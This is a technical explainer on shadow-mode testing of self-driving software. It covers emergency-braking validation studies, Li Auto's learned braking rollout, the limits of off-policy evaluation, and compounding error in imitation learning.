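Fleets are good at finding rare faults of this kind. A car making 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If one decision in a million misses its deadline, a single car shows the fault about once every 14 hours, and an afternoon on a test bench will probably miss it. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce about 7,200 late decisions a day. Engineers could then check whether they cluster in heat, in heavy traffic or after a particular software update. The candidate may have only spare computing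 capacity to run on, so some of this lateness would disappear if it were in control.

Engineers can also check commands against fixed limits. A steering angle that the car can't physically reach is wrong in any traffic, and so is a command to accelerate and brake fully at the same time. But shadow mode can also create faults. Many controllers add up past errors and steer harder the longer an error lasts. In shadow mode their commands have no effect, so the error persists and the command can climb to its limit, even if the controller would work normally with the steering connected. Engineers need to hold or reset the controller during a silent run, or they will count this effect, called windup, as a defect.

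Silent running also measures timing only up to the software's command. It can show that the software requested full braking after 40 milliseconds, but not how long the brakes would take to build up pressure. To measure that, engineers need a car that actually brakes, usually on a test track.

### Why emergency braking is the strongest case

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. AEB intervenes so rarely that staff can review every intervention. Each one is also brief, so the surrounding traffic has little time to respond. The decision is binary, so reviewers only have to judge whether the car should have braked, rather than compare two paths that might both be reasonable.

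AEB also requires a different counterfactual from most driving. To judge a path around the van, reviewers need to know what would have happened if the car had taken it, but an emergency brake was necessary if the car would have hit someone without it. In shadow mode the car doesn't apply the silent system's braking, so the log comes close to showing what would have happened without that braking.

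A driver's own braking can make a correct activation look false. Suppose the woman is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 22 metres ahead. The silent AEB activates, and she brakes too, stopping just in time. The log contains no collision because she braked, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would wrongly call the activation false.

Reviewers also have to agree on what makes an intervention "necessary". *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) identifies three definitions in the literature: the driver would want the intervention, the situation is dangerous by some objective measure, or a collision would otherwise happen. Drivers want different things, and no measure of danger is generally accepted. The third definition is the clearest, but it requires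 reconstructing what would have happened if nobody had braked.

### Reconstructing the drive without the brake

Betschinske and Peters made this reconstruction with what they call a "hypothetical ego" (engineers call the car under test the *ego vehicle*). They kept the path that the real car took but replaced its speed along that path. From the moment the AEB predicted a collision, the hypothetical car continued with the acceleration it had at that moment, as if the driver had noticed nothing. If its speed was *v* and its acceleration *b*, the distance it covered after *t* seconds was:

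*d*(*t*) = *v*·*t* + ½·*b*·*t*²

Everyone else moved exactly as in the recording. The method classed the activation as justified if the hypothetical car touched the other road user within the prediction window of up to five seconds, and as false otherwise.

In the pedestrian example, the hypothetical car keeps going at 50 km/h and covers the 22 metres in about 1.6 seconds. The activation was justified if the recording shows the pedestrian in the car's path at that moment, and false if she had already stepped back onto the pavement.

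The reconstruction assumes that the pedestrian would have moved the same way if the car hadn't slowed down. But she may have walked on because she saw it braking, and would otherwise have jumped back. Betschinske and Peters accept this risk because the window is short and the system deals with objects in front of the car. The assumption fails in longer manoeuvres, such as merging, where drivers respond to each other throughout.

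To test the method, they wrote a deliberately simple AEB that predicted every road user's movement five seconds ahead. Once a predicted collision had persisted for more than 0.3 seconds, the AEB braked moderately if the collision was less than 1.6 seconds away, and fully if it was less than 0.6 seconds away. They ran it on drone recordings of German traffic rather than logs from a vehicle fleet. It received the position and speed of everything in its field of view directly from the dataset, so it did not have to interpret camera images.

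The simulated system produced 358 brake events. In 108 of them, one of the two road users left the recorded area before the predicted collision, usually because the drone covered only a small stretch of road. Of the remaining 250 events, 169 came from 602 kilometres of driving at intersections, while nearly 36,000 kilometres in the motorway dataset produced none. Total distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly such a test exercises the system.

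The researchers then set aside another 46 events with possible data faults. In 38 of these, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, as though they had collided. The method classed 36 of the remaining 204 events as justified and 168 as false. The high share of false activations is weak evidence about commercial systems, because the researchers built this one to be easy to understand rather than to perform well. They also designed the method to err towards calling an activation false, so that it would not count a dangerous fault as a success.

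Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged the same events from overhead replays. Before learning the method's result, they answered four questions, including whether they found the situation critical and whether they considered the activation justified. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Values above 0.8 usually count as strong agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across the four questions, and all three people agreed on the overall verdict in 73% of events.

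Some of this disagreement probably came from the replays, which showed rectangles from above instead of the driver's view, but some concerned real borderline cases. After the three had seen the method's results, at least one of them was neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36 "justified" activations. In 18 of those, the driver could have avoided the collision by accelerating slightly less or braking very gently. The method showed that a driver who changed nothing would have crashed, but an alert driver would hardly have noticed an emergency. Doubts were rarer in the "false" group, arising in 15 of 168 events, all of which involved someone passing close by without contact.

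Human reviewers also make clear mistakes. All three reviewers missed one of the events with overlapping outlines, although they had been told to flag such faults. A reviewer may also approve an activation for the wrong reason, for example when the system brakes for a non-existent object in a scene that looks dangerous. Betschinske and Peters recommend using their method for now to support human reviewers, not to replace them.

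### Li Auto's test before and after switching on the brakes

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto used shadow mode as the first stage in releasing a learned automatic emergency braking (AEB) system to customers. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company staff, describes how the model learned mostly from unlabelled driving data. One network produced labels and another learned from them. The first network's mistakes can reinforce themselves under this method, and the team had seen it lead to "seemingly inexplicable false activations" in ordinary driving. Li Auto therefore had good reason to watch the system before connecting it to the brakes.

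For the first 10 million kilometres, the model ran in customers' cars with its braking disabled. Staff reviewed every activation, and a team of AEB specialists checked each one independently. They counted more than 100 valid activations for every false one. Li Auto then enabled braking. Over the next stage of more than a billion kilometres, the cars drove 35% further per accident than with the company's earlier system, which used only hand-written rules.

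The paper's abstract gives the 100:1 ratio for the whole billion kilometres, but the definition in the body counts only activations from the first 10 million kilometres, about 1% of the distance. Wang and colleagues report no such ratio for the period when the cars were actually braking.

Li Auto also withheld the absolute counts, citing a compliance review, which makes the 101:1 ratio hard to interpret. Staff could have found 202 valid activations and 2 false ones, meaning the car braked needlessly once in 5 million kilometres, or 20,200 and 200, meaning it did so once in 50,000 kilometres. The formula also sets the denominator to at least one, so 101 valid activations and no false ones would give the same ratio.

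For safety, the relevant measure is the rate of unnecessary braking per kilometre. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the worked AEB example in ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving. The standard treats unnecessary braking as hazardous because the car behind may hit the braking car. In the example, unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver, and this limit is used to calculate how far the test cars have to drive. Li Auto's reviewers had the counts for such a comparison, but outsiders can't make it from the published ratio.

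The ratio also depends on how strict the reviewers were, and the paper doesn't state what made an activation valid. If reviewers called 9 of 1,000 activations false, the ratio would be 110:1. If a stricter team called another 50 borderline cases false, it would fall to 16:1. The Darmstadt labellers gave different answers on more than a quarter of their events, so a 5% shift is plausible. Li Auto's reviewers had the full context of each activation, which probably made their task easier. A second check should have caught careless errors, but it would not have corrected a lenient definition that both teams shared.

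The result with braking enabled is a different kind of evidence, because the system was acting. Driving 35% further per accident means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The company counted accidents from customers' reports and from impact sensors in the car body. Without the number of accidents, readers can't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance, though a fleet that drives a billion kilometres should have enough accidents to make a large chance difference unlikely. The comparison itself is a bigger uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues don't explain whether the cars with the older system drove in the same months, in the same cities or with similar drivers.

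Even so, the sequence is sensible. The silent stage could expose a model that braked for shadows or parked cars before anyone was hurt. The active stage then measured whether accidents became rarer, which a silent run cannot do.

### False activations and missed hazards

Neither the ratio nor the manual review covers the hazards for which the silent system failed to activate. Let *TP* be the number of valid activations, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of missed hazards. Li Auto's ratio is *TP*/*FP*. The share of hazards that the system catches is:

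recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

The ratio leaves out missed hazards (*FN*), so a system can score well by activating only when a collision is almost certain. If it caught 101 hazards, missed 900 and braked falsely once, its ratio would be 101:1 but its recall would be about 10%.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a simulation study of a backup emergency brake, shows how this trade-off arises. The brake responds only after signs of danger in several consecutive sensor scans, which filters out false alarms but delays braking. In simulated encounters with crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%, and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, or 24%. The designers accept these misses because they expect the main driving system to handle most crossing traffic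 first, so the same settings would be harder to defend in a car without such a system.

Silent running in customers' cars can also measure how often a system activates falsely in the actual mix of traffic, which those simulated trials did not reproduce. The trials contained about one avoidable collision for every two harmless encounters, while real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If a car met 10,000 harmless crossings for every dangerous one, then at the simulated error rates it would brake needlessly about 112 times for each dangerous crossing, and it would brake correctly in only three out of four dangerous crossings. Predicting the ratio of needless to correct braking on the road therefore requires knowing how common each situation is, as well as the simulated error rates.

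Li Auto tested for missed hazards in simulation instead, with 2,000 recorded accidents. The simulated car followed the recording until the AEB activated and then braked, while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A scenario scored 100 if the car avoided the collision. If it still crashed, it scored the percentage of its speed that it had lost by then, so braking from 60 km/h to 15 km/h before the impact earned 75. The rule-based system averaged 47.5 and the learned one 67.8. (The 67.8 belongs to a version trained on 100 million data windows. Customers received a version trained on a billion, and the safety score rose with the amount of data.)

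Safety and comfort did not always improve together. On a second set of 6,000 harmless scenarios, where needless braking lowers the score, the rule-based system scored 96.2 and the final learned one 97.7. An earlier training method had raised the accident score to 62.4 but lowered the harmless-set score to 81.7. On the accident scenarios alone, it would have looked like a large improvement.

Engineers could look for some missed hazards during a silent run by saving a clip of every crash and checking whether the AEB had activated beforehand. The paper doesn't report such a check for the first 10 million kilometres. The check would cover only the rare cases in which the driver failed to prevent a crash. Engineers could also collect cases in which the driver braked hard and the silent system did nothing, but these are ambiguous because an attentive driver often brakes before the situation is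 urgent enough for an AEB to activate. If she stops three seconds before a possible impact, a system designed to act at 1.6 seconds correctly hasn't activated yet, and the log doesn't show what it would have done at 1.6 seconds.

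## Why can a log not show how the world would have responded?

In shadow mode, each new camera image reflects what the human did, so the policy starts again from the human's situation at every decision. At ten decisions a second, a log of one hour's driving contains 36,000 actions chosen by the policy, but never the action it would have chosen next if one of them had been carried out.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the results of an action from records of people who took it for other reasons. Other researchers have proved limits on how much worse a policy can perform when it acts than its agreement with a human suggests. Both the estimates and the proofs depend on conditions that ordinary driving often doesn't meet.

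### Fifty decisions to brake

The woman is now on a motorway, driving at a steady 30 m/s (108 km/h) with another car 25 metres behind her. The silent policy would brake at 2 m/s², which is moderate braking. If it had control, then after *t* seconds the car would have fallen behind its recorded position by

½ · 2 · *t*² = *t*² metres

*Divergence* is this growing gap between the recorded situation and the one that the policy would have produced by acting.

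| Time since braking began | Speed of the imagined car | Distance behind the real car | Distance to the recorded follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 0 m | 25 m |
| 1 s | 28 m/s | 1 m | 24 m |
| 3 s | 24 m/s | 9 m | 16 m |
| 5 s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 0 m |

After five seconds, the recorded follower reaches the imagined car at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The real follower would probably have braked, so the log alone is not enough to blame the policy for a rear-end collision. If he had reacted after 1.5 seconds and then braked at 3 m/s², he would have come no closer than about 18 metres. If he had spent the first four seconds looking at his phone, he would have had 9 metres left and would have needed to brake at more than 5.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. The log does not show whether he was paying attention, because the woman gave him no reason to brake.

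The log can also misrepresent the policy. It contains 50 decisions for those five seconds, and all 50 may be "brake at 2 m/s²", because the car is still doing 30 m/s each time. If the policy had been in control, it might have braked for one second, reached 28 m/s and stopped braking. An engineer would then count 50 disagreements for what would have been one brief slowdown. A policy that would have kept braking until the car stopped in the fast lane could leave the same 50 entries.

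Many policies output a path for the next few seconds, and the log records it. But a policy in control would have replaced that path a tenth of a second later, using new images of the traffic around it. The saved path may depend on the driver behind slowing down, which he might not have done.

In the Darmstadt silent-testing method, the software under test steers a virtual vehicle, which can diverge from the real car. The sensors measure every object relative to the real car, so Wang converted the coordinates to the virtual car's position. If the virtual car is 9 metres behind, a lorry 40 metres ahead of the real car is 49 metres ahead of the virtual one. Wang also introduced two settings, a lifetime, which is how long each virtual vehicle runs, and a birth cycle, which is how often a new one starts. In the motorway example, a lifetime of one second keeps the gap between the real and virtual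 cars to a metre, but the braking has hardly had time to affect anyone. Five seconds would be long enough for the braking to affect the follower, but by then the recorded follower is in the wrong place.

### One outcome observed, the other never

Let *Y*(*h*) be what happens after a given moment if the car takes the human's action, and *Y*(*a*) what happens if it takes the policy's. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. The effect of using the policy at that moment is *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*h*). In shadow mode the car always takes the human's action, so *Y*(*a*) is never observed. Betschinske and Peters acknowledge that their reconstruction of emergency braking had to rely on assumptions, because nobody can determine precisely what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

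Doctors have the same problem, since they can't observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it. They get around it by giving the drug to a random half of the patients and comparing the averages. In shadow mode the new policy never acts, so there is no second group to compare. It resembles a trial in which every patient takes the old drug while the doctors write down when they would have prescribed the new one. More patients would improve the estimate of how well the old drug works, just as another billion kilometres in shadow mode would improve the estimate of how safely people drive.

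Some of what is missing from *Y*(*a*) is the machine's own later position, speed and sensor readings. Engineers can calculate the position quite well, because the physics of five seconds of gentle braking on a dry road is simple. Camera images are harder to calculate, because the imagined car may still be beside a lorry that the real car has already passed, and no camera recorded the view from there. Converting coordinates, as Wang did, moves the detected objects, but it can't reveal a motorcycle that was hidden from the real car and would have been visible from the imagined one.

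The log also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the policy's actions. How the driver behind brakes depends on his attention, his habits and how he interprets brake lights. Engineers can simulate that driver, but then they need evidence that the simulated driver behaves like real ones.

A log also lacks the physical contact that the policy's actions would have caused. If the human driver doesn't brake on a wet road, the log doesn't show how much grip the tyres would have had, so engineers have to assume how quickly the policy could have stopped the car. This is one uncertainty among several for a car, but it matters more for a robot hand, which does most of its work by touching things.

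### Reweighting the drives that did happen

*Off-policy evaluation* is the standard statistical approach to estimating *Y*(*a*) from old data. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) defines it as using data from one policy, the *behaviour policy*, to predict the performance of another, the *evaluation policy*. In shadow mode, the human is the behaviour policy and the silent program is the evaluation policy.

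The best-known technique is *importance sampling*. It gives more weight to recorded cases in which the human did something that the new policy would do more often, and less weight to the others. Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a traffic light that has just turned amber. The drivers braked in 900 of them and drove on in 100. Engineers counted a near miss in 9 of the 900 and in 5 of the 100, so the drivers' overall rate was 1.4%. The new policy would brake only half the time. Each braking case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each driving-on case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated near-miss rate for the policy is

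(0.56 · 9 + 5 · 5) / 1,000 ≈ 3%

and the engineers have learned this without letting the policy drive.

The calculation is sound under two conditions, which *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) states formally. One is *overlap*, which means that if the new policy might take an action in some state, the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking it there. Otherwise, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the log would contain no example of that action to weight.

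For many of the faults engineers worry about most, the logged actions do not overlap with the policy's. Attentive drivers practically never brake to a halt on an empty motorway or steer towards a concrete barrier. If a policy would do either, the log has no comparable case, however many cars contributed to it.

The other condition is that an action's recorded consequences must be the same as if somebody had imposed the action. The drivers who went through the amber light may have done so because they saw that the side road was empty. If they did, and the log doesn't include what they saw, 3% is too low for a policy that drives on without looking. The engineers also need to know or estimate the probability of each human action. In the example they had 1,000 similar approaches to estimate it from, but the narrow street with the van, the oncoming car and the woman's particular speed may occur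 only once.

### Why long drives leave almost nothing to weight

A drive involves many decisions, and each has its own ratio. As *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out, the weight of a whole sequence of *H* decisions is the product of the ratios:

*w* = ∏ π_e(*a*_t | *s*_t) / π_b(*a*_t | *s*_t), for *t* = 1 to *H*

Here π_e(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the evaluation policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and π_b(*a* | *s*) is the corresponding probability for the behaviour policy.

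Most driving policies are *deterministic*, meaning they always choose the same action given the same inputs. For such a policy, π_e is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. If the human chose a different action even once in a window, the whole product is zero and the window contributes nothing to the estimate.

Suppose the policy makes ten decisions per second, choosing from a short list of actions such as "brake", "hold speed" and "change lane", and agrees with the human on 99% of them. If the disagreements are independent, the policy matches the human throughout a ten-second window about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 95% agreement, this falls to about 0.6%. Over a three-minute drive with 1,800 decisions, a policy with 99% agreement matches the human throughout in only about one drive in 72 million.

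Real disagreements aren't independent but cluster in difficult scenes, so more windows survive than these figures suggest. The surviving windows are mostly easy ones, such as an empty motorway where any competent driver would hold the same speed. Because the human and the policy would have done the same thing throughout, those windows show little about how the two differ.

Policies that choose partly at random keep more windows, but the weights of those windows vary widely. Suppose the human picks either of two actions with equal probability at every step, and the policy differs only slightly, picking the first one 60% of the time. Each decision then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the variance of the weight after *H* decisions is 1.04^*H* − 1, which is about 50 after 100 decisions and 2,550 after 200. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 recorded windows would then be about as informative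 as 200 unweighted windows in the first case and 4 in the second. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of the final estimate must also grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this "curse of horizon". *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) examines two popular ones. Per-decision weighting adjusts each reward only for the decisions made before it, and stationary weighting adjusts for how often each policy visits a state instead of multiplying ratios along the whole path. Neither is guaranteed to reduce the variance when the task has a fixed length, but the paper gives conditions under which both do. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement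 Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) presents a method that estimates, step by step, how often the new policy would be in each state. The method performed better than the alternatives in long test problems, including some in which the policy could observe only part of the state.

These methods waste less of the data, but they can't add states that no driver reached. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with an approximate model of the environment, which can greatly reduce the variance. In the motorway example, that model would have to predict how the follower responds to braking, so the engineers would again need a simulated driver.

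### A steering angle never matches exactly

The 99% and 95% figures assume a short list of actions, but steering and braking are continuous. The woman turns the wheel to 1.37 degrees and the policy would have turned it to 1.41. With fine enough measurements, the two would almost never agree exactly, even when no passenger could feel the difference.

Importance weighting generally fails for a fixed policy. The weight is a ratio that exists only if the human has some positive probability of choosing exactly the policy's angle. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) explains that a behaviour policy usually spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any single point has probability zero. If both policies are fixed, the ratio is undefined for almost every action, according to *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic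 Policy Search* (2023). The same paper adds that the log cannot provide information about the next state under the untried policy, because it contains no data from that policy.

Engineers often accept near matches by replacing the policy's single angle with a narrow bell curve around it, called a *kernel*, and giving a recorded action more weight the closer it is to the centre. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* traces this idea to work by Kallus and Zhou on problems with a single decision, where the method works if outcomes change smoothly with the action. A wide kernel keeps more data but treats the results of 1.9 degrees as evidence about 1.4, while a narrow one avoids that error but leaves few cases to average.

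In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) chose the kernel's shape mathematically to minimise the combined error, and reported much better accuracy than other methods in their test domains. Their method evaluates one step at a time rather than multiplying ratios over a whole drive. A method that used a simple tolerance and whole-path weights would again run short of matches. If the tolerance let 90% of decisions count as matches, only about one 100-decision window in 38,000 would match throughout.

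Using a tolerance also assumes that nearly equal actions have nearly equal results. This is usually true of steering on an open road, but it can be false when the car is passing a parked van with 10 centimetres to spare, or when a driver is deciding whether to pull out ahead of a lorry.

### How a small error rate can become a large cost

At 30 m/s, a car that points half a degree too far left moves 26 centimetres sideways every second. If a policy in shadow mode has this fault, the human driver still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the policy makes every decision from there and the recorded error stays at half a degree. If the policy were in control, the car would be 79 centimetres off its line after three seconds unless the policy corrected the drift. Whether it would do so depends on how it responds to camera images from that position, and the log contains such images only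 if people also drove there.

Long before carmakers advertised shadow mode, researchers studied this problem in robots that learn by copying people. In *behaviour cloning*, engineers record a human expert's actions and train a policy to predict them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory of machine learning doesn't apply to such a policy, because it assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and a policy that acts changes its own later inputs. The result is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a policy was trained or tested on and those it meets when it acts.

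Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the situations that the human reaches. Engineers can estimate ε directly from a shadow log when the actions come from a short list. Let *T* be the number of decisions, and let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Ross and Bagnell's result is then:

policy's total cost ≤ human's total cost + ε*T*²

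If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the extra loss would be at most ε*T*. The second factor of *T* allows for a policy that never recovers from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this intuitively. The first mistake happens at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and a policy that never recovers incurs loss at every remaining step.

If ε = 0.0001 (99.99% agreement with the human) and *T* = 100, the expected extra cost without compounding is at most 0.01, or one bad step in every 100 windows. With compounding, the bound is 1, or one bad step per window on average. If the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the expected extra cost is about 0.5. About 99 windows in 100 would contain no mistake, and the other would go wrong for about 50 steps, because the first mistake comes halfway through on average.

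For a drive ten times as long, with 1,000 decisions, the two bounds are 0.1 and 100, so the worst case is a hundred times as bad. Growth this fast has to stop eventually, because the total over *T* steps can't exceed *T*. At this error rate, the bound reaches that ceiling after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of driving.

A worst case of this size can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The formula for the expected number of mistakes describes a chain of yes-or-no answers in which a slip reverses every later answer until the next slip. With an error rate ε of 0.0001 and 100 items,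 it gives 0.5 mistakes per sequence, fifty times as many as the error rate alone suggests.

Driving is usually kinder than this. A car that drifts by ten centimetres can steer back, and most traffic tolerates small errors. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number *u*, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and doesn't grow with the length of the drive. They then prove:

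policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *u*ε*T*

In this second bound, ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. A shadow log can't measure it, because the log contains the situations that the human reached. A policy could agree with the woman 99.99% of the time in the middle of the lane and still make the wrong choice every time it was 79 centimetres to the left.

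### DAgger lets the policy drive

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert first demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings. The policy then performs the task, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy encounters. The engineers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the policy and repeat the process. From the new examples, the policy can learn to recover from bad situations that the expert would have avoided.

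DAgger has to let the policy act because Ross and colleagues assume that nobody has a good enough model of how the world responds, so the only way to sample the situations the policy gets into is to run it. This reverses the roles of shadow mode, with the policy controlling the machine while a human expert silently records what she would have done. Optionally, the expert also takes control for some decisions, mainly in the early rounds, when the policy would otherwise spend its time in hopeless positions.

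They tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A simple program steered the kart five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. When they trained the program only on a human player's laps, adding more laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

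In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrations never showed Mario in that position. If the researchers had run the policy in shadow mode while the expert played, Mario would never have stood against an obstacle, and the log would not have shown the fault.

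Both games put the player back after a fall, so 20 rounds of mistakes do no harm. A carmaker that used DAgger on public roads would need a safety driver for every round and would take on the risk that shadow mode avoids.

### When the length of the drive does not matter

Some later theory is more encouraging about copying from recordings alone. Ross and Bagnell's basic analysis counts wrong actions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead trained the policy with the *log loss*, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, so 1% incurs a heavy penalty and 99% a very small one. With this loss, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance need not grow with the length of the task.

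This result requires that the training be able to produce a policy that behaves exactly like the expert. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and the total reward for the task must stay within a fixed range however long the task lasts. If every step can add its own penalty, that range grows with the length of the task, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion. This is still slower than growth with the square of the length, but it requires a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square can be unavoidable when every step can add a penalty and the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as drivers do.

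One step in their proof applies directly to shadow mode. Let ρ be the share of whole windows in which the policy disagrees with the human at least once, and *R* the range of the total payoff. Then the policy's average result can be worse than the human's by at most

*R* · ρ

The human and the policy would follow the same path until their first disagreement, so engineers can compute ρ on the human's drives and the bound will hold for the policy's own drives. For a policy with a short list of actions, a silent run gives a guarantee without any assumption about how other drivers react.

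But the guarantee is weak. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.0001 and windows of 100 decisions, about 1% of windows contain a disagreement. If the only outcome that counts is whether the car crashes, *R* is 1, so the policy could cause at most one more crash per 100 windows than the human. A hundred ten-second windows last 17 minutes, so the bound for a policy with 99.99% agreement is about 3.6 extra crashes an hour. At 99% agreement with independent disagreements, ρ is 63%, and the bound is practically useless.

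Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. Relative to the expert, the copied policies did about as well on long tasks as on short ones, and slightly better on long tasks in the Atari game. In both tests the expert was a trained program rather than a person. They still expect instability to occur in practice, and they say their main result may not account for a mismatch between the expert and the available policies, among other things. Such a mismatch is likely in driving, because a person may act on a siren or a glance from a pedestrian that the policy's sensors don't pick up.

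### Close imitation with continuous actions

Requiring exact agreement is also a problem for continuous actions such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can be arbitrarily close to zero while its actions almost never match the expert's exactly. Under the strict count, which requires an exact match, ε and ρ are then both 1. The reassuring results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on exact matches, which a deterministic policy with continuous actions can't achieve.

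Simchowitz and colleagues then asked what happens if the match is only close. They considered systems that seem harmless: the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The expert is deterministic and reacts smoothly. Even so, they constructed a family of problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator can end up with an error of at least about

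1.05^*H* · ε

up to a constant factor and a ceiling. Here ε is the size of the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own data, such as a fraction of a degree, and no longer the probability of a mistake. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds for any learning method that uses only recordings, including methods that know the costs.

The proof uses two possible worlds and an expert for each. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. An imitator that copies the expert closely will therefore be unstable in at least one of them. An imitator that did nothing would be stable in both but would be a poor copy.

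In their simulation of such a system, silently comparing the policies with the expert would have ranked them in the wrong order. Ordinary behaviour cloning started close to the expert, but its error then grew steadily. Random inputs and no input gave larger errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be difficult, so it proves that such cases exist but does not settle whether driving is one of them. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, but its results did not get worse as tasks got longer. The outcome depends on whether the imitator, the machine and its surroundings are stable together. If they are, the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task. For plausible values (a disturbance that shrinks by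 10% per step, and a policy whose output changes no faster than its input), the multiple is 30. If the surroundings themselves are unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

If engineers knew how the system responds, they could reject every policy that makes it unstable, which would remove much of the difficulty. Carmakers have good models of how their own cars respond to the steering wheel, which helps with lane keeping, but they have no comparable model of how the driver 25 metres behind will respond.

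Some policies also avoid the worst case. In the same simulation, a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without using new observations. Varied data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning works well if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. A fleet has an advantage here because its cars can record how thousands of drivers wander within their lanes and steer back. Few of those drivers drift 79 centimetres over the line and recover, and those who do are probably tired or distracted, so their driving is a doubtful example to learn from.

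## Does matching the human driver predict good driving?

The easiest way to score a policy in shadow mode is to compare its plans with what the human did, because the log already contains both. Researchers have tested how well such scores predict driving by letting the same policies drive in a simulator. A policy's distance from the human's path predicted its simulated driving poorly, and in one large comparison the policies that matched people most closely drove the worst. Newer scores, which check each plan for collisions and progress, predict simulated driving much better, but they are less reliable for ranking the strongest policies.

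### What a disagreement can mean

In the narrow street, the policy planned to pass the van, but the woman driving waited behind it. There are at least five possible explanations for the difference seen in the clip.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The policy made an error | It underestimated the oncoming car's speed | The car's positions later in the clip |
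| The driver made an error | She was reading a message and missed a wide gap | A view of the driver |
| Both choices were acceptable | The gap was wide enough, but she was in no hurry | An agreed standard of good driving |
| They had different destinations | She wanted to park behind the van | The rest of the drive |
| She noticed something the sensors missed | She heard a child shouting behind the van | Usually nothing in the log |

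Engineers need to improve a policy that misjudges speed, and they may need to add a microphone to pick up the child's shout. In the other three cases they have nothing to fix. Some disagreements have little to do with safety. Cui Dixiao described one to Su in which the driver coasts to save fuel, the algorithm doesn't, and the shadow system uploads data from three software modules.

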